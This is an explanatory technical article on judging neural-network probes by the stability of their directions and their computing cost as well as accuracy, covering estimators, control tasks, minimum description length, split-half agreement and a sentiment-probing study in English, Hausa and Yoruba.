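# Judging probes of neural networks by stability and computing cost as well as accuracy

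## What a probe measures and how its stability is expressed

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a neural network's internal activations, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a review is favourable, or whether a statement is true. The network stays frozen while the probe trains. If the probe then does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the label. Researchers usually report only a probe's accuracy.

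Accuracy alone is not enough for many current uses of probes. People interpret a linear probe's direction, compare it with others, and add it to a model's activations to change what the model writes. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges probes by accuracy, by the stability of the direction under small changes to the training data, and by computing cost. Its benchmark measures accuracy and computing cost on six language models, and stability on three of them.

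### Layers, representations and linear probes

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. A layer's output for a given input is the representation at that layer, a vector h with d entries. In many language models, d is several thousand. A language model produces one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and probing studies often use the last token's vector to represent the whole text.

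The linear probe in its present form goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. At each layer, Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the label, without letting this training change the network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Later layers cannot hold more information about the picture, since each layer works only from the previous layer's output. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use, so a linear probe measures how accessible information is rather than how much of it a layer holds.

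For a yes-or-no label, the matrix W reduces to a single weight vector w. The probe computes the score w·h + b and predicts yes if the score is positive. The vector w is perpendicular to a flat boundary between the two classes, and b shifts the boundary without turning it. The probe's direction is w scaled to length 1.

### Three estimators

The simplest way to get a direction is to average the representations of each class and subtract:

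w = μ₁ − μ₀

This mean difference involves no training. It also ignores how the representations vary within each class, which Fisher's discriminant takes into account:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here S is the within-class covariance, a d × d matrix that measures how much each coordinate varies, and how the coordinates vary together, among examples of the same class. Fisher's direction maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the score.

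For example, suppose the class means lie 2 apart on coordinate A and coincide on coordinate B, the noise on each coordinate has standard deviation 1, and the two noises have correlation 0.8. The mean difference uses only A and classifies 84% of examples correctly. Fisher's discriminant corrects for the correlation by subtracting 0.8 times B from A, which cancels much of the noise in A and raises accuracy to 95%.

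Logistic regression reaches a direction by optimisation. The ridge-logistic probe minimises

(1/n) ∑ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over w and b, with labels yᵢ = ±1. The first term penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or barely on the right one, and the second keeps the weights short. Gao and colleagues first standardise every coordinate (subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation), choose λ by accuracy on a validation set, and afterwards divide each weight by the same standard deviation to return to the original coordinates.

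The estimators are closely related in theory. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) connects two of them with the family (S + cI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. A very large c gives the direction of the mean difference, and c near zero gives Fisher's discriminant if S has an inverse. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data also gives Fisher's direction. The estimators give different directions when data are limited.

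Scoring any of these probes requires held-out examples. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the threshold set by b. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

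### Presence, interpretation and steering

Held-out accuracy is directly relevant when a researcher only wants to know whether a layer carries some information. However, an accurate probe may still be relying on something that is only correlated with the label.

A probe's direction can mislead when read as a description of the concept. In the example of A and B above, the negative weight on B would suggest that the concept lowers B, but the concept has no effect on B, and the weight is negative only to cancel noise. Sadeghi and Becker distinguish in general between a probe's filter, which is the best set of weights to multiply the activations by, and the pattern along which the classes actually differ, which is the mean difference. The same caution applies to inferring from a small angle between two directions that two concepts, or two models, have something in common.

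Steering means adding a probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on Llama 2 models' representations of true and false statements, then used the probes to steer the models as they processed false statements. A score of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, steering with the mean-difference probe scored 0.77 and steering with the logistic regression probe scored 0.13, although the two probes had very similar accuracy on the test statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

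Sadeghi and Becker ran a more controlled comparison in three newer models. They tested directions across their family while holding the side effect on unrelated text constant, so that no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more. Probing AUROC was highest at a moderate c, between 0.96 and 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as far as the mean difference did, but for sentiment it steered about as well. How much worse the most accurate probe is at steering therefore varies a good deal by concept and model, and can't be predicted from its accuracy.

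### Why equal accuracy does not fix the direction

Suppose two features are independent within each class. Positive examples average +1 on both features, negative examples average −1 on both, and the noise on each feature has standard deviation 0.5. A probe that uses only the first feature, with its threshold at 0, misclassifies an example when noise shifts that feature more than two standard deviations toward the other class, so it is right 97.7% of the time. A probe that uses only the second feature is equally accurate. The two probes' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0. If the later layers of the network used only the second feature, adding the first direction to the activations would raise the first probe's score without changing the network's output.

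With enough data, a probe with access to both features uses both. The best direction is the diagonal, which gets 99.8% right, but accuracy changes little near it. Directions 30 degrees to either side of the diagonal still get 99.3% right, although the cosine between those two is only 0.5. On a test set of 300 examples, each would make about one more error than the diagonal. A real representation has thousands of coordinates, many of them related to the label, so a probe's direction can vary far more with almost no loss of accuracy.

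With fewer examples than dimensions, the training data only weakly constrain the direction. Requiring w to give each of n examples exactly the score its label calls for yields n linear equations in d unknowns. If the examples are linearly independent, a solution exists for every labelling, including a random one. Adding to w any vector perpendicular to all n examples leaves every training score unchanged, and with 500 such examples in 4,096 dimensions there are 3,596 linearly independent vectors of that kind. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features can overfit until its measurements are meaningless. Held-out examples guard against that mistake, but they do not make the direction unique.

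Real probing data are often separable in this sense. Gao and colleagues tested 168 combinations of layer and dataset and found a linear boundary with no training errors in 152. They treat this count only as a diagnostic because some fits had not fully converged.

The estimators respond to the shortage in different ways. Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution on separable data, because doubling a separating w always lowers the loss. As w grows, its direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The few examples at the edge of the gap determine that direction, so removing some of them can change it. Adding a ridge penalty gives a single finite solution, which depends on λ. Fisher's discriminant cannot be computed because S has no inverse. Letting c shrink to zero in Sadeghi and Becker's family does not solve this, because the limit is the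 part of the mean difference perpendicular to all the within-class variation in the sample, and every training example of a class gets the same score along that direction. The mean difference can be computed for any number of examples, and each example contributes only a small, equal share to its class average.

Probe directions fitted to different samples can predict almost equally well and still differ substantially. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits one direction to 941 people's choices between pairs of answers. It also splits the people into two halves and fits a direction to each. The direction from one half predicts the other half's held-out choices with an accuracy of 0.670, compared with 0.672 for that half's own direction, although the cosine between the two directions is 0.37.

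### Measures of stability

Most studies express stability through the cosines between the directions found by refitting a probe. To get the mean pairwise cosine, researchers fit the probe K times on altered versions of the data and average the cosine over all pairs of fits. Gao and colleagues use 20 fits, each leaving out a random 20% of the examples, and take the absolute value of each cosine, so that a direction and its reverse count as agreeing.

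Another choice is to compare each refit with the direction from the full dataset. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, does this with steering vectors trained on subsets of the data. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reports such a cosine alongside the split-half agreement, which is the cosine between directions from two halves that share no examples. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, average the split-half agreement over 100 random divisions:

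r = (1/100) ∑ d(S_b)·d(S̄_b)

where d(S_b) and d(S̄_b) are the unit-length directions from the two halves of division b. They keep all sentences on one topic in the same half. Otherwise the two directions could agree because the halves share topics, and the figure would overstate how well the direction carries over to new ones.

Instead of using the cosine, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, sum the variance of each weight across refits, which gives the trace of the weights' covariance matrix. *α-TCAV* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name total variance. It is zero only if every refit returns identical weights. Its size depends on the units, however, because doubling all the weights quadruples it. Units differ enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama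 model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. If the weights are first scaled to length 1, the trace equals 1 minus the expected cosine between two independent refits, so either measure can be calculated from the other.

### Why the values do not compare across protocols

Although cosine always runs from −1 to 1, a 0.9 from one study may not be comparable with a 0.7 from another, because refits usually share data, and therefore noise, to different degrees. Refits on two separate halves of a dataset share no examples. If two runs each drop a random 20% of the examples, about 80% of the examples in one run also appear in the other. A bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the dataset, contains about 63% of the distinct examples.

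For the mean difference one can work out the consequence. Treat the fitted direction as a true difference (the signal) plus an averaging error (the noise), and assume that in thousands of dimensions the errors from different examples are close to perpendicular to each other and to the signal. The cosine between two fits of equal size is then

(signal² + shared noise²) / (signal² + total noise²)

Gao and colleagues give the version for independent samples, where the shared noise is zero. The table applies the same reasoning to four protocols in two cases. In the first, the labels are random, so there is no signal. In the second, the signal and noise have equal length in the full-data fit.

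| Directions compared | Data in common | Cosine with no signal | Cosine with signal equal to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refits, each without a random 20% | about 80% of each refit | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| One such refit and the full-data direction | the whole refit | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Two bootstrap samples | about 63% of the distinct items in each | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Two disjoint halves | none | 0.00 | 0.33 |

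A mean-difference direction fitted to random labels therefore scores 0.80 under the first protocol, which could be mistaken for stability. A pairwise cosine of 0.90 in that protocol corresponds to a split-half agreement of only about 0.38. These exact figures hold only for the mean difference, because a logistic probe weights its examples unevenly, but overlap between training sets will inflate agreement for any estimator that fits noise. The preference data show the same ordering. When trained to convergence, refits that differed only in the random seed agreed at 0.9999, refits on different splits of the data from the same 941 people at 0.86, and refits on separate people at 0.37.

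Split-half agreement, by contrast, underestimates stability because each fit uses only half the data. The Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the agreement between fits to two separate full-size samples. It raises the 0.33 in the table to 0.50, the same value the formula gives for two such samples. Said and colleagues use the correction in part of their analysis and caution that its assumptions may not hold for a network's representations.

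Measured stability also depends on which data the protocol keeps fixed. Wenkmann and Garreau study directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. For every refit, they redraw the random examples with replacement from a large pool but keep the same concept examples. Their trace therefore excludes variation due to the choice of concept examples.

Two random directions in d dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.0125 for d = 4,096. Almost any two fitted directions will exceed this, so chance is a weak baseline. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels, under the same protocol as the real fits, gives a much more demanding one.

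The cosine between two probes depends on the coordinates used, so these must be fixed before values are compared. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on standardised coordinates, so that their cosine is 0. If the raw coordinates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, dividing by these gives raw weights of (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.9998. The probes still give every example the same scores. The standardised cosine counts each coordinate equally, whereas the raw cosine here depends almost entirely on the coordinate that varies least. Steering adds a vector in raw coordinates, so the raw direction is the relevant one for that purpose.

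If the question is whether two probes rank examples alike, neither cosine answers it. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses a covariance-weighted cosine instead:

w₁ᵀCw₂ / √(w₁ᵀCw₁ · w₂ᵀCw₂)

where C is the covariance of the representations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores over the data, and *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses a measure of the same kind to predict how a probe will do on a new dataset. It accounts for the odd result in the preference data, where the two halves' directions had a raw cosine of 0.37 while their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92. The directions differ mostly along dimensions in which the data hardly vary. That does no harm to someone who wants only the scores, but anyone who adds one of these directions to the activations also adds the part on which the two halves disagree.

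## Part-of-speech probes: early evidence that accuracy misleads

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. Linguists have labelled large collections of text this way, so researchers often used the task to find out what language models represent. Probes did very well on it, but in 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes on an untrained network tagged words nearly as accurately as probes on a trained one. Probes on the trained network were clearly more accurate only when Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data.

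A part-of-speech probe can score well by memorising each word's usual tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb", whatever the word's role in the sentence. Such a probe is accurate on most words, but its accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

### Control tasks and selectivity

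In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this capacity for memorisation directly. They gave each probe a second task, the control task, with the same inputs and the same 45 tags but no linguistic content. For each distinct word (a word type), they drew one tag at random, with each tag about as likely as in the real data, and assigned it to every occurrence of the word. If "walk" draws "preposition", it counts as a preposition both in "they walk" and in "a long walk". The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Even a probe that has memorised every tag in the training data has to guess the tags of test words that did not occur there.

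Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks with hidden units between input and output. ELMo's bottom layer (layer 0) gives each word a vector that does not depend on the sentence, and layers 1 and 2 take the surrounding words into account. The following percentages are for layer 1.

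| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes tag parts of speech about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn almost any arbitrary assignment of tags to words. Cutting it to 10 units removes much of that capacity and lowers tagging accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the usual way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help. For a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

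Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but not that it did. Hewitt and Liang looked for further evidence in the errors of ten linear and ten one-hidden-layer probes. The hidden-layer probes often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined two separate cues, "proper noun" and "ends in s", into a distinction that the network does not make. But these probes were better than the linear ones at telling adjectives from nouns, so their extra capacity was not all harmful.

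Selectivity also changes comparisons between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on layer 1, 96.6% on layer 2 and 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of layer 0. Layer 2 was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for layer 1 and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a probe can identify words more easily from layer 1, and that this may account for the layer's small lead in accuracy.

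### Code length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduced a measure of how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In this setup, a sender knows the labels, a receiver has only the representations, and the measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions require few bits. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate it.

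Online coding includes that cost without sending any weights:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Sender and receiver each train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random seed.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

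With blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, the code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − ∑ᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose there are 800 words and four possible tags. The table gives made-up costs for real tags, which follow a simple pattern, and for random tags, which the probe has to memorise.

| Words sent | Words the probe has trained on | Real tags: bits each | Real tags: total | Random tags: bits each | Random tags: total |
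|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All 800 | | | 390 | | 700 |

By the last block the probe predicts both sets of tags equally well, so a test at that point would show no difference between them. The code for the random tags is still nearly twice as long, because the probe needed more examples to predict them that well. Sending all 800 tags without a probe would take 1,600 bits.

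Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's data and control task, with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They split about 950,000 training words at eleven points, from 0.1% to 100% of the data.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
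| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity is negative. Even so, the code for the real tags is much shorter than the code for the random ones.

They then repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers and 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Results for the real tags changed little, with accuracy between 93.5% and 93.7% and code length between 163 and 173 kilobits. Results for the control tags varied much more, with accuracy from 92.7% to 97.2% and code length from 275 to 438 kilobits. Code length therefore also depends on the probe setting, but the variation was too small to change which task had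 the shorter code.

The random seed also affected which layer scored higher. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2; with another, 97.38% and 97.48%. These gaps amount to roughly 60 to 100 of the 56,684 test words. Over five seeds, the code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which the sender transmits the weights explicitly but only as precisely as necessary. Its length is

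L = KL(β‖α) − E[∑ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the KL divergence measures in bits how far β has moved from α. The second term is the average number of bits needed to send the labels when the weights are drawn from β. This code gave similar results, with 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control tags at layer 1. The training procedure also removes hidden units that the probe does not need. At layer 1 it cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control tags.

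Selectivity and code length do not always rank layers the same way. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, but the code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1. This is probably because a layer's selectivity is lower when a probe can easily identify words from it, but any information that helps predict the real tags, including the word's identity, can shorten their code.

### The case for the most accurate probe

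Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of restraining probes at all. They take the purpose of a probe to be estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected cost per label, H_q(T | R), can never be lower than it. Hence

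I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. On this account, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation contains the structure or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

They also object that the control task removes ambiguity from the language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. A lookup table is then the ideal solution, and choosing probes for high selectivity amounts to choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They would use a stronger probe to correct errors such as the mislabelled names ending in "s".

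They point out an awkward consequence of their definition. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, almost certainly gives different vectors to any two different sentences. In principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. We would therefore learn only about the language from a perfect probe, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make the information easier to extract, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously. Code length is one attempt at such a definition.

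For each of eleven languages, they trained 50 probes on BERT, kept the best, and compared it with the best probe on fastText, which gives every word a single fixed vector. In English, uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. BERT did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse. But BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about the tag than fastText's, because they also determine which word they stand for. Even the best of 50 probes evidently failed to extract all of it, so in practice their estimate still depends on the probe and on the amount of training data.

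Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, use a probe to learn how a network arranges information, while Pimentel and colleagues use one to measure how much information is there. Later the same year, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together, because either alone gives absurd results. A code that merely identifies each word beats BERT at part-of-speech tagging if only the simplest probes count, and probing becomes the same as building the best possible tagger if accuracy is the only criterion. They add that code length is not a neutral measure of complexity, since the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights depends on the distribution agreed on in advance.

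*Pareto Probing* also partly blames the task. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary made from the training data gets 86% of English words right. On dependency parsing, which requires finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, BERT clearly beat fastText, scoring 0.57 to 0.40 on a measure that combines accuracy over a range of probe complexities.

### Control tasks after 2020

Researchers still use control tasks to catch false positives. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained nonlinear probes on six language models for a task about the colours of objects. In all six, the probe ranked the correct answer in its top ten at least 82% of the time, but control probes did as well or better.

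A control task is useful only if it matches the shortcut a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe might be detecting only position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. Noël adapts the idea to directions that were never trained on the labels used to score them.

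If the training and test data share no word types, a probe can't use memorised tags at test time. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives this as one reason for not using control tasks on its character-counting probes. Selectivity can also be negative when the information is present. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probed for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, which depend more on the sentence than on the word. Selectivity rose steadily during training in both models but stayed below zero, because random labels tied to words were easier to predict than these properties.

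*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can learn a control task. Its probe uses the language model itself, steered by a trained prompt, and reaches 74.48% on control tags, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. This gap, the probe's selectivity, is smaller than for the other probes in the paper, but a separate test suggested that this probe learned less of the task on its own than the others did.

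### Probes across fifty training runs

Voita and Titov varied the probe's seed. The network's own training also depends on a seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training data. To study that dependence, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models for *PolyPythias* and added five from the existing Pythia suite, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differ only in their seeds, and the collection includes about 7,000 checkpoints saved during training.

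They fitted linear probes for seven tasks, among them parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, and trained them with the variational code. At each checkpoint they recorded three things:

- macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that gives every label equal weight;
- the code length as a fraction of its value for the untrained network;
- the angle between the probe's weights at that checkpoint and at the previous one, where 0° means that they span the same directions and 90° that they are perpendicular.

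F1 and code length began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000 of 143,000. The angle peaked early and fell to about 20° by the end. Curves from different model sizes were very similar, with average correlations of 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for code length and 0.94 for the angle.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that representations remain similar across seeds, but their probes support only the narrower claim that representations develop along similar curves. This is because each angle compares two checkpoints from the same run. The angle also roughly follows the learning rate, so smaller training steps may explain part of the late decline. The researchers did compare runs directly on the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. By the end of training, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

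An earlier experiment with the same probing method did compare directions between seeds. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed five BERT models trained from different seeds and found only minor differences in F1, but the angles between their probes for the same task exceeded 80°. These large angles don't show that the probes are unstable, because separately trained networks have no common coordinate system. If a network's coordinates are renumbered throughout, its output stays the same but its probes have different weights. Testing a probe's stability requires refitting it on the same network.

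### Why a short code does not fix the direction

Selectivity and code length help separate the probe's contribution to a score from the representation's, but neither involves comparing the weights of two fits. In the earlier example of two equally informative features, the two single-feature probes would have the same code length on average, even though their directions are perpendicular.

The variational code can even be shorter when the data determine the direction poorly. If a weight can vary without harming the predictions, the sender can transmit it less precisely and save bits. When many directions predict the labels about equally well, specifying one of them takes few bits, and a refit on new data may well find a different one.

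Online coding retrains the probe on growing portions of the data, ten times with Voita and Titov's eleven split points, but the code length depends only on the probes' predictions. For linear probes, one could also compare the ten directions with almost no extra computation. However, each portion contains all the earlier ones, so the cosine similarities between the directions would overstate their agreement.

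## Sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba: accurate probes, unstable directions

Said and colleagues compared refitted directions on the same network and also reported probe accuracy. They looked for sentiment in four language models, using short messages in English and two major West African languages, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language had 100 pairs of messages, four pairs on each of 25 topics. One message in a pair expresses pleasure and the other annoyance. Native speakers wrote the Hausa and Yoruba messages without seeing the English ones. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and AfroLlama, a model for African languages.

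Said and colleagues computed each direction as the mean difference between pleased and annoyed messages. They used ten topics to choose the layer with the highest split-half agreement and the other fifteen to compute the reported figures. Using the same topics for both would have inflated the result, because they would have been reporting the best of several dozen noisy values. Each of the 100 random splits put seven whole topics in one half and eight in the other, so each direction was computed from 28 or 32 pairs. To measure accuracy, they trained a logistic probe on the 40 pairs from the first ten topics and tested it on the 120 messages from the other fifteen.

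The table shows results for the final token's representation. The logistic-weights column comes from a separate test in which the probe was refitted on each half of 20 of the splits.

| Language | Model | Agreement, mean differences | Agreement, logistic weights | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 | 0.516 | 98.3% |
| English | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 0.676 | 100% |
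| English | Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 0.397 | 99.2% |
| English | AfroLlama | 0.737 | 0.481 | 96.7% |
| Hausa | Gemma 4 E2B | 0.703 | 0.298 | 76.7% |
| Hausa | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.762 | 0.292 | 80.8% |
| Hausa | Gemma 4 12B | 0.598 | 0.148 | 80.8% |
| Hausa | AfroLlama | 0.589 | 0.332 | 86.7% |
| Yoruba | Gemma 4 E2B | 0.101 | −0.016 | 62.5% |
| Yoruba | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.399 | 0.180 | 68.3% |
| Yoruba | Gemma 4 12B | 0.185 | 0.116 | 62.5% |
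| Yoruba | AfroLlama | 0.329 | 0.133 | 74.2% |

E2B on Yoruba had the lowest agreement between mean differences, at 0.101. The 95% interval runs from −0.100 to 0.302, so the directions from the two halves may be unrelated. The probe at the same layer labelled 75 of the 120 messages correctly (62.5%, with an interval of 54.2% to 71.7%), which is better than the roughly 60 expected from guessing but still poor. The Yoruba results therefore show only that a label can be somewhat predictable even when its mean-difference direction is barely reproducible.

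Agreement and accuracy fall together across the three languages, as one would expect if the models simply represented sentiment less clearly in Yoruba. Within a language, they do not always move together. On Hausa, AfroLlama has the lowest agreement of the four models but the highest accuracy. When Said and colleagues averaged the representations of all tokens instead of taking the last one, AfroLlama's English directions had an agreement of only 0.463, although the probe was 91.7% accurate.

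Choosing a layer by agreement did not reduce accuracy overall. For comparison, Said and colleagues also chose a layer by the probe's cross-validated accuracy on the same ten topics. Of the twelve cases in the table, the probe at the layer chosen by agreement was more accurate than the probe at the layer chosen by accuracy in four, less accurate in four and equally accurate in four.

### Mean differences and logistic weights

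The headline comparison pairs the agreement of one estimator with the accuracy of another, so the agreement of the refitted logistic weights also matters. These weights agreed less than the mean differences in all 23 available combinations of model, language and token method, with a median agreement of 0.18 compared with 0.52. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them.

These figures are also the study's best evidence that a very accurate probe can have an unstable direction. With averaged tokens, E2B's English probe scored 94.2%, but the agreement between logistic weights fitted on separate halves of the data was only 0.182.

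It is less clear how far the advantage of mean differences extends. Said and colleagues used an untuned penalty of C = 1 (λ = 1/n in the ridge-logistic formula) for every probe. A heavier penalty would probably have raised agreement, because it makes a probe depend more evenly on the training examples. The researchers also chose each layer by how well its mean differences agreed, which favours that estimator. The gap might have been smaller with tuned penalties and layers chosen for the probe's own stability.

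### How an unstable direction can still predict

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) restates the signal-and-noise formula for mean differences in terms of sample size and dimension. Suppose each class has n examples in d dimensions, every coordinate has standard deviation σ, and the class means lie ρσ apart. Each half of the data then has n/2 examples per class. The error in its mean difference has an expected squared length of 4dσ²/n, while the true difference has a squared length of ρ²σ². The expected split-half agreement is therefore

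r ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

On a Qwen model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, the formula matched the measured agreement to within 0.0008 at every depth.

With 30 examples per class, 1,536 dimensions and class means six standard deviations apart, κ is 0.70, and the directions fitted to the two halves of the data have a cosine of only 0.15. The mean difference from all 60 examples still classifies about 94% of new examples correctly. Its cosine with the true direction is only 0.51, because small errors add up over 1,536 coordinates. But the class means are still about three standard deviations apart along the fitted direction, which is enough to classify most examples correctly.

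Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the 94% is only an illustration. Said and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which their experiment doesn't test: the features that predict sentiment may differ between topics, and many boundaries may separate the classes about equally well.

### Correcting for half-size samples

Doubling n in the formula doubles κ, which gives the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r). For E4B on English, the correction raises 0.870 to 0.93, the agreement expected between two separate samples of fifteen topics each. For E2B on Yoruba, it raises 0.101 to only 0.18.

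With k times as much data, the expected agreement is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Solving for k gives an estimate of how much data a given level of agreement requires. To reach 0.8 on Yoruba, E4B would need about six times the seven or eight topics in each half, or roughly 45 topics. E2B would need about 36 times as many, or roughly 270, but this estimate is very uncertain because the interval around E2B's agreement of 0.101 includes zero. Low agreement on thirty pairs may therefore be due to the small sample rather than the lack of a consistent sentiment direction in the model.

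Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, tested the correction on simulated psychological experiments. Averaging many random splits and then correcting the average predicted the correlation between two repeated measurements better than a single split into odd and even trials. The formula does not work for negative values, turning −0.6 into −3, for example. Said and colleagues leave the corrected figure undefined when the value is negative.

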